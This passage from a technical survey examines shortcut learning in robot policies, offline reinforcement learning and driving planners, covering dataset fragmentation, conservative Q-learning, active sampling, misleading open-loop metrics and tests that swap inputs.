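If all the images are identical, the exponential is always 1 and so is the diversity, which increases as the images get further apart. The constant $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. With $t = 20$, a pair at distance 0.1 contributes 0.82 to the average, and a pair at distance 0.5 contributes less than 0.01. The *disparity* between sub-datasets uses the same formula, but with $x$ and $y$ drawn from different sub-datasets, and is averaged over all pairs of sub-datasets. Fragmentation is the ratio of disparity to diversity, so it is high when each sub-dataset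 forms a tight cluster far from the others.

They applied these measures to 27 sub-datasets that several well-known policies had used. The sub-datasets were far less diverse than standard image collections and formed separate clusters, whereas the image collections overlapped. Even DROID, a robot dataset designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than the image collections. Of 182,158 task instructions, only 165 occurred in more than one sub-dataset.

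### What overlap does to the cue

Xing and colleagues also derive how diversity and overlap affect the correlation. Let $u$ be what matters for the task, such as the instruction, and $v$ what doesn't, such as the camera position. They assume two sub-datasets of equal size, with $u$ and $v$ independent inside each. They measure the correlation by the normalised mutual information

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)},$$

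where $H(\cdot)$ here means entropy in bits. It is 0 if $u$ and $v$ are independent and 1 if each determines the other. When the sub-datasets share no values of either variable,

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ is the sum of the four entropies of $u$ and $v$ inside the two sub-datasets. Two laboratories with one camera position and one task each have $C = 0$, so the measure is 1. If each has four equally common positions and four equally common tasks, $C = 8$ and the measure falls to 1/3.

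This kind of diversity weakens the cue but doesn't remove it. The unnormalised information $I(u,v)$ stays at exactly 1 bit, because the camera position still identifies the laboratory that made the recording. A policy can use the camera position to narrow eight possible tasks to four, but it now needs the instruction to choose among those four, so training encourages it to use the instruction.

Overlap between the sub-datasets attacks the cue itself. Xing and colleagues give the bound

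$$\bar{I}(u,v) \le \frac{4-C_{\text{overlap}}}{C+4-C_{\text{overlap}}},$$

where $C_{\text{overlap}}$ adds up how often the shared values occur in each sub-dataset. It reaches 4 when the sub-datasets share every value, and the bound is then zero.

The proof of the bound works only if shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets, and the bound can fail when they aren't. Suppose two laboratories use the same two cameras and the same two tasks, and choose camera and task independently. The first uses camera 1 in 90% of its recordings and task 1 in 90%, while the second uses each in 10%. The bound is zero, but the true value is 0.32, and the camera predicts the task correctly 82% of the time. A small overlap between the laboratories' recordings therefore turns complete fragmentation into an imbalance like the one on the bookshelf.

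The theory also doesn't explain why policies rely on images more than on words when both identify the sub-dataset. Xing and colleagues found that images from different laboratories differ more than the instructions do, and they suggest that this is the reason. In a linear model, moving the sub-datasets $k$ times further apart along one feature makes the initial gradient for that feature about $k$ times larger, so the model learns it sooner.

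### Experiments with cameras and objects

In a controlled test, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm moves a bowl to a plate. They made two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and its own starting positions for the bowl. They then tested policies with camera angles from one sub-dataset and bowl positions from the other. When both ranges were narrow and far apart, all three types of policy followed the camera angle and never succeeded. Wider ranges, or ranges closer together, weakened the shortcut and eventually led to some successes. More starting positions also helped the two policies that received instructions, but not the third, a diffusion policy that received only images.

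Adding camera angles reduced performance when the angle depended on the task. With two angles across ten tasks, several tasks shared each angle. When Xing and colleagues gave each task its own angle, the success rate of MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, dropped to zero in the same test.

They repeated the test on a real arm with π0, a model its developers had already trained on large robot datasets. Every recording in the original fine-tuning data showed two objects on the table. One camera filmed only the task of moving the first object, and another filmed only the task of moving the second. They swapped the cameras for the test runs, and human judges scored each run from 0 (no shortcut) to 1 (clear shortcut).

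| Fine-tuning data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Each task from one camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a task with a third object from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same, plus generated images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object links the sub-datasets. If it makes up half of each camera's recordings, the normalised mutual information falls from 1 to 0.4. The training data still showed each original task from only one camera, but the policy stopped following the cue. The experiment had no control with an equal number of extra recordings of the old pairings, so part of the gain could come from having more data. The generated images are better evidence on this point, because they added viewpoints without any new demonstrations.

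Xing and colleagues also tried *object augmentation*, in which a program cuts objects out of images and pastes them into scenes from the other sub-dataset. The average shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in a simulator. For these simulated runs, they measured whether the policy followed the shortcut, not whether it completed the task. They haven't shown that either kind of augmentation works on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment.

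Models trained on the same data don't all learn the shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the camera-angle test on more models. With the angles furthest apart, π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of crossed trials, while the much smaller SmolVLA never did. But SmolVLA completed only 10% of those trials, so avoiding the shortcut didn't mean it had learned the task.

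Several cues together can mislead even a model that resists one of them. On a real robot, Gerigk and colleagues paired the colour of a cup with the side on which the robot should place it. SmolVLA never followed the colour. When a towel in the background was also paired with the side, SmolVLA followed the cues in 27.5% of crossed trials. For a version with an older vision-language network, the rate rose from 17.5% with colour alone to 100% with both cues. They trained each model once per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain.

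### What to collect

These results support recording each task with several backgrounds and cameras, and reusing them across tasks. If a laboratory can't vary everything, Xing and colleagues recommend holding some factors fixed and varying the others independently. A fixed background can't predict the task, though the policy may fail when the background changes.

The order of recording also matters. In one part of Open X-Embodiment, people moving in the background changed the scene during collection. The laboratory recorded its tasks in blocks, so each task came to have its own background. In another part, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, which did no harm. Switching between tasks throughout the day would break the link between task and background with little extra effort.

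Collectors can also check for a cue before training a policy. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) trains a classifier to predict the instruction from the image alone. On LIBERO, the image left almost no uncertainty about the instruction. The shortcut is therefore available, although Gerigk's results show that a given network may not take it.

Adding data without breaking the correlation can't fix a fully fragmented dataset, because every new recording fits both the false rule and the true one. *PerturBot* (2026) likewise notes that more demonstrations of the same kind keep the cues predictive. Data that vary the cue help. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), an increase from 100 to 10,000 simulated environments raised success under changed camera perspectives from 27% to 43%. Choosing recordings better may take less effort than a hundredfold increase.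 *Scale Up Strategically* (2026) kept the number of demonstrations fixed and shifted them towards the parts of the instruction that the policy tended to ignore, which worked better than the other collection strategies it tested.

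## Whether learning from rewards avoids the shortcut

Most of the policies in the bookshelf and robot experiments were trained by behaviour cloning, which does not use rewards. A learner that uses rewards can learn that an action was a mistake even if the logging policy took it often. Whether this protects it from a shortcut depends on which mistakes the log contains and how closely the learner must follow the logged actions.

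### When rewards expose a bad habit

Suppose an operator who ignores the demand replaces the controller in the heating system. The operator leaves the heater as it was in nine steps out of ten and picks a setting at random in the tenth. The previous action predicts the logged action with 95% accuracy, so behaviour cloning learns to repeat the previous action, and the heater is at the right setting only half the time.

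Learning from rewards corrects this habit. When the sensor and the previous action disagree, the setting the sensor indicates earns 0.9 on average and the previous setting earns 0.1, because the operator's choices are unrelated to demand. A learner that maximises reward will follow the sensor and be right 90% of the time.

Rewards help much less if the log comes from the original controller, which earned 1 for every action because it knew the demand. Suppose that it again makes a fraction $e$ of its choices at random, and let $p$ be the probability that the sensor is right when it disagrees with the previous action. The average logged reward for following the sensor in those steps is

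$$\frac{p\,(1-e/2)}{(1-e)\,p+e/2}.$$

The formula for the previous action is the same with $1-p$ in place of $p$. The sensor's setting therefore looks better only if $p$ exceeds one half, which happens once $e$ passes 1/9, the same threshold as for behaviour cloning. With 10% random actions, the averages are 0.947 for the sensor's setting and 0.953 for the previous action, so the learner still copies the previous action.

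The missing demand also distorts estimates of longer-term value. Q-learning treats its input as the full state. If the input omits part of the state, the estimated value is an average over all the states that look the same, weighted by how often the logging policy visited them. The learned policy will visit them in different proportions. Learning a model of the system doesn't remove the problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (2022) derives an upper bound on the error in a policy's estimated value, and this bound rises with the share of irrelevant variables that the model uses.

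### How pessimism can restore the copy

Pessimism can make a learner ignore what the rewards show. In the idle operator's log, the previous setting accounts for 95% of the actions when the two inputs disagree, and the sensor's setting for 5%. Consider conservative Q-learning with unlimited data, and count only the immediate reward. Setting the derivative of its objective to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\sigma(a)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

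where $y$ is the average reward and $\sigma(a)$ is the action's softmax share. The two settings tie when both shares are one half:

$$0.9-9\alpha = 0.1+0.47\alpha, \qquad \alpha\approx 0.084.$$

For any larger $\alpha$, the policy copies the previous action, although the log shows that this is usually wrong. More data doesn't change the threshold, but more varied actions raise it. If the operator changed the setting in a quarter of steps, the threshold would rise to 0.6. These numbers depend on the scale of the rewards, so they don't apply to other tasks.

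*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places offline methods on a continuum from exact copying of the logging policy to unrestricted reinforcement learning. A strong penalty for departing from that policy moves a method closer to copying, so it shares the weaknesses of imitation.

Pessimism corrects a different error that some researchers also call a spurious correlation. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term for a link between uncertainty and estimated value, which makes a poor action look good because the log has little information about it. The idle operator's log has no such uncertainty, since unlimited data gives accurate averages for both settings, and the mistake there comes from the penalty itself.

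### What happens without pessimism

Removing the penalty brings back errors about actions that are rare in the log. Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments with paired agents show how serious these errors are. In the basic version, called *tandem learning*, the active and passive agents start with different random weights but train on identical batches in the same order. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were good enough for the active agent.

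The two networks usually gave similar values to the actions the active agent preferred, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, their preferred actions differed in more than three quarters of the states, on average. In about 12 games, the passive network also greatly overestimated some values.

Ostrovski and colleagues then tested whether the passive agent failed because its training targets came from its own faulty estimates. They gave it the active agent's targets. The passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but its scores improved only a little. In the version with a frozen policy, they replaced Q-learning with regression on the returns that followed each logged action. The network fitted these returns, but the policy based on it still collapsed because the network's values for unusual actions were wrong.

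Training the passive agent for more updates on the same data made it worse. It did much better when it learned to reproduce the active network's outputs, and in some games it performed as well as the active agent. Those outputs probably help because they include values for actions the active agent didn't take.

The tandem results show that accurate rewards for the logged actions are not enough to choose between actions, which an agent must do to correct a shortcut it has learned. The results are not evidence of shortcut learning, though, because these errors can occur without a misleading cue. Pessimism avoids many of these errors by keeping the policy near the logged actions, but it may also preserve the shortcut.

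### A brake light that predicts the right action

In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether conservative Q-learning picks up false cues. Their first environment, Traffic-World, is a small grid in which an agent queues behind other vehicles and must pass a traffic light to reach its goal. A tile in the corner of the image flashes yellow whenever the vehicle ahead is stopped or blocked, like a brake light.

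The light stays green in most of the log's 7,000 episodes. In some it turns red while the agent is behind another vehicle, and in only a couple it turns red while the agent is at the front of the queue. Stopping when the tile is yellow and driving otherwise is the best action on 98% of the logged points, so the agent can nearly always ignore the traffic light.

Gupta and colleagues evaluated the policies in four situations:

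- The road is clear and the light is green, but the tile flashes yellow. An agent that relies on the tile stays where it is.
- The road is clear and the light is red, but the tile is off. An agent that relies on the tile drives through the red light.
- The agent starts behind traffic, and the light turns red when the agent reaches it.
- The agent starts behind traffic and the light is always green, as in most of the log.

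With the tile in the images, conservative Q-learning did worse for much of training and needed four times as many training steps to reach the solution it found without the tile. It still reached that solution, which fits Spencer's Easy regime.

Training for longer is riskier in offline reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. Gupta and colleagues note that performance does not rise steadily, and that after a certain point further training fits the network to the pessimism penalty and makes it worse at the task. An engineer may therefore have to stop before the rare cases have had much effect.

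### Choosing which logged steps to train on

Their remedy is *active sampling*, which trains more often on some steps than on others but leaves the log and the objective unchanged. The false cue is not known in advance, so to find the steps that expose it, the method selects those where the learner is uncertain.

The learner trains several Q-networks on the same batches. Their absolute values can differ by a constant without affecting which action is best, so the method compares advantages, which it computes for network $i$ as

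$$A_i(s,a)=Q_i(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\sigma_i(a')\,Q_i(s,a'),$$

where $\sigma_i(a')$ is again the softmax share. The score of a logged step is the variance of $A_i(s,a)$ across the networks. Gupta and colleagues tried this with the logged action and with the action that the learner currently prefers. A third variant scores each step by its *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the estimated value and its training target.

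Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Train on uniformly drawn steps for one pass, because the uncertainty of an untrained network is a poor guide.
2. Compute a score for every step in the log.
3. Draw each batch with probabilities proportional to the scores, and train with the usual objective.
4. Recompute the scores every few updates.

If 2% of the steps are telling cases and score ten times as high as the rest, they make up 17% of each batch. In Traffic-World, Gupta and colleagues checked one such case, in which the tile flashes but the logging policy still moves up a space. After the first pass, these steps were in the 98th percentile of the uncertainty scores.

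Learning was about as fast with active sampling on the data with the tile as with uniform sampling on the data without it. The variance scores were more reliable than the error-based score, which led to good solutions early in some runs but gave results that varied widely across seeds.

The quality of the uncertainty estimate also matters. In a later experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained a group of three networks and a group of ten on identical samples. Both groups learned faster when the ten networks chose the samples than when the three did.

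### A maze and a racing game

In the second environment, an agent starts at the bottom left of a maze and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a goal. The log has 6,000 episodes with the goal at the top right and 200 with the goal at a random place, so heading for the top right is enough to reach the goal in nearly all of these episodes. (The two counts are swapped in an appendix, but the paper's analysis fits the version given here.)

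When the goal was placed at random in testing, active sampling reached uniform sampling's best score in half as many training steps, but both ended at similar scores. Lower-scoring agents trained with uniform sampling could still reach the top right corner of difficult mazes, so they had learned to navigate but not to locate the goal.

Performance with the fixed goal levelled off after 10,000 to 20,000 steps. Someone who tested only on episodes like those in the log would have stopped training there, when the uniformly trained agent was still worse at finding other goals.

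To test more realistic logs, Gupta and colleagues used Atari games and drew the previous action on the screen, much as de Haan had done for imitation. They trained agents with conservative Q-learning on 20 games, with and without this addition, and the confusion appeared in only a few. They continued with Enduro, a racing game that rewards overtaking cars, because displaying the previous action consistently slowed learning and lowered the final score in that game.

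In Enduro, active sampling raised the best reward by about 40% compared with uniform sampling on the same images. Smaller random samples of the log show that the amount of data was not the main obstacle:

| Share of the log used | Uniform sampling | Variance, logged action | Variance, preferred action | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 470 | 780 | 560 | 560 |
| 70% | 570 | 850 | 810 | 820 |
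| 90% | 660 | 1,000 | 890 | 980 |

The best variant performed better with half the log than uniform sampling did with 90% of it. Scoring the whole log takes a lot of computation, so Gupta and colleagues also tried updating only the scores of the steps in each batch. The final reward was slightly lower, and training took twice as many updates because many scores were out of date.

Active sampling can only use informative cases that are already in the log. It may also waste training on noise, because the error on a step with a random reward stays high however often the network trains on it. Gupta and colleagues leave noisy rewards to later work. They ran the policies in the environment after every pass to decide when performance had peaked, which a purely offline learner can't do.

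### Why most of the games showed no confusion

The results from the other Atari games suggest that drawing the previous action on the screen is often harmless, as Spencer found for imitation on standard control tasks. Like the observations in those tasks, an Atari screen shows most of what a player needs.

The 40% gain is therefore an estimate for a game that Gupta and colleagues selected because it showed the problem, and the average gain over all 20 games would probably be much smaller. However, the Traffic-World and maze results show that conservative Q-learning will follow a cue if the log rarely contradicts it, so the null results don't establish that reward learning is safe in general.

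Gupta and colleagues compared ways of sampling, but they did not compare learning from rewards with behaviour cloning on the same logs. Their results therefore can't show whether the rewards protected the learner in the unaffected games or whether the cue would not have harmed any learner there. The experiments show that a policy trained on rewards can still learn the shortcut, but they don't measure how much rewards reduce it.

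### Good policies from wrong rewards

A high score on a standard benchmark may not depend on the rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline learners on logs in which they had replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. Some of the resulting policies performed well, and a few beat policies trained on the true rewards.

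In one striking case, the log came from a partly trained policy controlling the Hopper robot. Episodes end when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. The logged episodes lasted 457 steps on average, and a cloned policy lasted 541. Policies trained with ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, lasted 808 steps with the true rewards and between 997 and 1,000 with each of the three wrong ones.

Li and colleagues attribute this to two factors. The first is a *survival instinct*, their term for how pessimism makes the learner look for behaviour that it can continue without leaving the data. The second is a bias in how people collect logs. When the Hopper falls, its episode ends, so the longest runs are also the best. A policy that stays within the data for as long as possible must therefore stay upright, whatever the rewards are.

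"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises the logged reward while staying among the logged states and actions. If every policy that stays within the logs is nearly optimal, the rewards hardly matter. If both good and bad policies do, the learner needs correct rewards to choose between them.

The scores for conservative Q-learning, where 100 is expert performance, show both cases. When Li and colleagues used the wrong rewards, they also removed the steps in which the robot falls, so the table includes scores for true rewards with the same steps removed.

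| Log | True rewards | True rewards, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Hopper, mixture from training | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Walker2d, partly trained policy | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| HalfCheetah, partly trained policy | 57.2 | no falls | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 30.7 | no falls | 1.0 | −1.4 | −5.4 |

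HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot whose episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length does not reflect quality. The rewards clearly matter there, because with wrong ones the learner does little better than imitating the log. On Walker2d, once the falls are missing, the score is just as bad with true rewards as with zero rewards, so the zero rewards do not explain the drop from 81.4 to 2.0. ATAC and a related algorithm, PSPI, were much less affected by the missing falls.

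The mixed logs from training should weaken a shortcut by adding variety, but they also made most learners more dependent on correct rewards. A policy can stay within the data in many ways, and only some of these are good.

These results weaken benchmark scores as evidence that a learner has learned a task. A pessimistic learner that scores well may have learned which actions cause success, or it may have stayed within a log in which nearly everything works. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues suggest training the same algorithm on wrong rewards as a control. If the score barely changes, it depended mostly on the log rather than the rewards.

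The survival instinct does not protect against a shortcut that stays within the data. In the original heating log, the sensor and the previous action disagree in 14% of steps, so a policy that copies its last action never encounters an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues warn that if a log's bias conflicts with what the user wants, even correct rewards may not produce the right behaviour. The agents they trained on wrong rewards also benefited somewhat from the true rewards, because the researchers used true scores to choose each algorithm's settings before the final runs.

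### Mistaking luck for skill

Decision transformers use rewards differently, by predicting the action that accompanied a given return. When returns depend on chance, this creates another false cue, because a high return can follow a poor action.

Suppose the log contains a safe action that always pays 1 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 10. Every logged run with a return of 10 includes the gamble, so if a user asks the model for a return of 10, it will gamble every time and lose 8 on average.

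The problem remains even if the log contains a reliable way to earn 10. Suppose that 1% of the runs take a skilled action that always pays 10, and the other 99% gamble. Among the runs that earned 10, the share that gambled is

$$\frac{0.99\times0.1}{0.99\times0.1+0.01\times1}\approx0.91.$$

The model therefore gambles 91% of the time when given a target return of 10, and earns about −6.3 on average. More data from the same source won't change this. A value learner also averages over the gamble's losses, so it values the skilled action at 10 and the gamble at −8. But because the skilled action is so rare, conservative Q-learning would choose it only if $\alpha$ were below about 0.36, by the earlier formula.

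Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, state exactly when asking for an outcome works. Let $I(\tau)$ be the outcome of a run $\tau$, such as its return, and let $z$ be the outcome that the user requests. A model that has learned the logged probabilities perfectly can reliably achieve $z$ if and only if

$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}) = p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,I(\tau)=z).$$

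Selecting the runs that achieved $z$ must not change how the environment appears to respond to actions. The gamble violates this condition, because it always wins in the runs that earned 10.

ESPER replaces each run's return with the average return of a group of similar runs, then trains a decision transformer on these averages. A network sorts the runs into groups, and is trained to form groups that help to predict the actions but not the environment's next state. Runs that differ only in luck should then end up in the same group. In the example, all gambles get the label −8, so a request for a return of 10 leads to the skilled action.

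Paster and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks with chance events, in which the best possible average return is 1:

| Task | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between two gambles and a sure reward | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an opponent who sometimes fails to block | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| A simplified version of the puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

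Part of the Connect Four log comes from a player who always plays the rightmost column, which works only if the opponent fails to block. The paper is inconsistent about the decision transformer's result in this game; its text gives a return of at most 0.2. In 2048, increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of a five-million-step log did not improve the decision transformer's performance.

ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of how the environment responds, and its results can vary with the training settings. Paster and colleagues also point out that most offline benchmarks are close to deterministic, which hides the problem. On a deterministic task, repeating the actions of a lucky run produces the same result.

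### Reward-driven shortcuts in recent tests

More recent experiments confirm that rewards alone don't make a learner ignore false cues, although the agents in these experiments collect their own data. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained PPO to balance a pole using 12 inputs, four that described the system and eight that were spurious. The agent earned returns of 416 to 490 while the spurious correlation held, and 14 to 23 when it no longer did.

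*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning to choose between a web search and a Python interpreter. During training, factual questions, which a web search usually solved, came with a particular pair of formatting tags. When the experimenters added the same tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web instead of running code.

Neither experiment tests an offline algorithm, so they don't show whether newer offline methods resist shortcuts better than conservative Q-learning does. Those methods still have to balance learning from rewards against staying close to the logged behaviour. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes conservatism as the field's dominant design principle, applied through imitation terms, limits on the policy or pessimistic value estimates.

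## Why scores on held-out logs miss the shortcut, and what altering the inputs reveals

Engineers usually check a learned policy by training it on a random share of the logged runs and measuring how well it predicts the actions in the rest. This check misses shortcuts because both sets of runs come from the same process, so a cue that predicts the actions in one set predicts them equally well in the other.

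Let $\ell(\pi,h)$ be the loss of policy $\pi$ after history $h$. A held-out score estimates the average on the left, but the policy's performance in use depends on the average on the right:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi_\beta}\big[\ell(\pi,h)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\big[\ell(\pi,h)\big].$$

A larger held-out set makes the estimate of the left-hand average more precise but gives no information about the difference between the two averages. In the heating example, an engineer who relied on this score would choose the copying rule, however large the held-out set was.

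### A planner without cameras

The best-known real case comes from nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 driving scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore by cars with cameras and LiDAR (a laser scanner). In the usual open-loop test, a planner receives the data up to some moment and proposes the car's path for the next three seconds. The main metric is the *L2 error*, the average distance in metres between the proposed positions and the human driver's. The *collision rate* is the share of proposed positions at which the car would overlap a recorded vehicle or pedestrian.

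*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner trained without camera or LiDAR data. Its input was 21 numbers giving the car's position and heading in four past frames, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. A small three-layer network turned these into a path.

This planner had an average L2 error of 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 1.03 m for UniAD, two well-known planners that detect road users and map the road from camera images. Its collision rate of 0.19% was between VAD's 0.14% and UniAD's 0.31%, and the difference from VAD amounts to two or three of the 4,819 test samples. Zhai and colleagues call the planner a toy that couldn't function on a real road, and conclude that the test does not measure what it should.

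They also added the inputs one at a time. With past positions alone, the error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, then velocity to 0.35 m and the command to 0.29 m. The command reveals part of the answer, because "turn left" means the logged car moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds. But VAD and UniAD received the same command, and the blind planner beat both even without the command.

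### Tracing the scores to the car's own motion

The blind planner's past positions came from a competent human driver, so they may also have revealed something about the future. Li, Yu and colleagues therefore removed them in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) and kept only the velocity, acceleration, turning data and command. They called this version Ego-MLP and compared it with VAD and UniAD, each with and without data on the car's own motion. Earlier papers had computed the metrics differently, so Li, Yu and colleagues scored every planner with the same code. They also added a *kerb collision rate*, how often the proposed path crosses the edge of the road.

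| Planner | Input | L2 error (m) | Collisions | Kerb collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | Motion | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | Motion and command | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | Cameras and command | 1.25 | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Cameras, motion and command | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Cameras and command | 1.03 | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Cameras, motion and command | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |

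A rule of driving straight ahead at the current speed had a lower L2 error than either planner without motion data, although a car following it would leave the road at a bend. Adding motion data cut VAD's L2 error by 70%, to 0.37 m. Ego-MLP, which uses motion data but no cameras, had an error of 0.35 m, so cameras did not reduce the error further once a planner had motion data.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the data. The car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, and a planner can usually predict such driving by projecting the car's current speed and direction forward. Speed is also a legitimate input, because it largely determines where a car can be in three seconds. The L2 error is therefore small for any planner that receives the speed as input. The remaining differences come from moments when a driver has to react to something, and these are too rare to affect the average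 much.

### Faults in the metrics

The collision rate is too imprecise for these comparisons, although it should be higher for a planner that ignores other road users. The standard code divides the road into 0.5 m squares and counts a collision when the car and an obstacle share a square. Zhai and colleagues found that this method counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions, although no car had hit anything. With 0.6 m squares, the figure was 3%. These false collision rates are far larger than the differences in collision rate between planners.

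Developers can also improve one metric while making another worse. UniAD normally ends with a step that moves the planned path away from obstacles. Li and colleagues found that this step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the kerb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83%, because it ignored where the road ended. Their own metric has a similar weakness, since a planner that never moves will rarely hit a kerb.

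### Valid actions that earn no credit

An open-loop score can also mislead when no false cue is involved. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate phones and websites by clicking and typing. Several actions are often equally good on the same screen. For example, a user can open an app from the home screen or search for it, but the log contains only what one person did.

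They construct an example with a single decision and three possible actions:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the demonstrated action | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability of another valid action | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Probability of an invalid action | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Matching score on the log | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| True success rate | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Policy 2 has twice the matching score of Policy 1, but its success rate is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for Policy 1. Policy 2 chooses the demonstrated action more often, but it also chooses the invalid action more often and the other valid action less often. The matching score doesn't reflect that second change because it counts both of those actions as mismatches.

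Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the success rate $J$ of a policy in a task of $H$ steps:

$$J \;\ge\; 1 - H\,C\,\big(1 - M - \bar\eta\big).$$

$M$ is the matching score and $\bar\eta$ is the average probability of valid actions that earn no credit, so the bracket is the rate of invalid actions on the logged states. $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the log, similar to the ratio in Spencer's analysis. The proof assumes that the log covers every state the policy reaches, and that a run can fail only if it includes an invalid action.

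With 20 steps, an invalid-action rate of 1% and $C=1$, the policy succeeds at least 80% of the time. With $C=5$ the bound is zero, so the same score guarantees nothing. In the three-action example, $C$ is 1 and the problem comes entirely from $\bar\eta$. In the heater example, only one setting is ever right, and the problem comes entirely from $C$. A high matching score with a low success rate therefore doesn't show that the policy has learned a shortcut.

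The logged labels may also be wrong. Yang and colleagues report that roughly 20% of the actions in AndroidControl, a widely used set of phone tasks, have the wrong type or position. A policy that reproduces these errors would score better than one that acts correctly.

### What open-loop scores are still good for

Li and colleagues criticise the nuScenes results but defend open-loop testing in principle. A closed-loop test needs a simulator that produces realistic camera images and makes other drivers react realistically, and nobody has fully solved either problem. A planner may therefore do well in the simulator and badly on the road. Open-loop tests use real recordings, including complex traffic that is hard to simulate. Li and colleagues ask for datasets with fewer easy scenes and for several metrics that cover different kinds of mistake, and they say that the kerb metric alone leaves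 many problems unsolved. They also doubt that removing the motion data would make results on nuScenes reliable.

In simulation, researchers can measure both a policy's open-loop error and its success rate, and so test how far to trust the error. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldToken*, used behaviour cloning to train 50 policies to do 23 kitchen tasks with a simulated robot, with two training runs for each combination of five network sizes and five dataset sizes. The two measures agreed on the large differences. Increasing the data from 50 to 2,900 demonstrations per task reduced the error on held-out actions by 47–57%, depending on the network, and raised the success rate by 33–39 percentage points.

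Open-loop error and success rate disagreed on some smaller differences between policies. With 2,900 demonstrations, enlarging the network from 85 million to 649 million parameters lowered the open-loop error from 0.091 to 0.084, but the success rate fell from 59.5% to 58.3%. Open-loop error can show that one policy has learned far more than another, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two good policies.

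### Training a model on the suspected cue alone

Ego-MLP is an example of a *cue-only baseline*, which needs only the log. The engineer picks a suspected cue, trains a small model with only that cue as input, and scores it on the same held-out runs as the full policy. Scoring a fixed rule such as "repeat the last action" or "keep going at this speed" also helps.

If the cue-only model does about as well as the full policy, the score can't show that the policy has learned anything beyond the cue. It also doesn't establish which inputs the policy uses. The policy may use its other inputs without gaining anything from them on these runs, just as Gerigk's smallest robot model did not follow the camera angle although the angle predicted the task.

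A cue-only model can score well even if the policy hasn't learned a shortcut, because the cue may be all that the task requires or may contain part of the answer, as the nuScenes command does. A policy may also rely on a shortcut when the cue-only score is low. In the bookshelf demonstrations, a model that saw only the background would have scored well below one that checked for a book on top, but the trained policy still often chose the wrong pull.

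### Swapping one input and keeping the rest

To find out what a policy has learned, the engineer has to change its inputs. In a *swap test*, the program takes a logged step, replaces the cue with its value from another step, and leaves everything else as it was. It records how much the policy's output changes, then repeats this for each of the other inputs.

A policy shows signs of a shortcut when its output follows the cue but hardly changes when the inputs that should determine the action change. Lee's drone policy, for example, followed a swapped command but barely reacted to a swapped camera image or goal. The test needs to check both responses because a strong reaction to the last action can be justified, but a drone flying through a forest should also respond to its camera.

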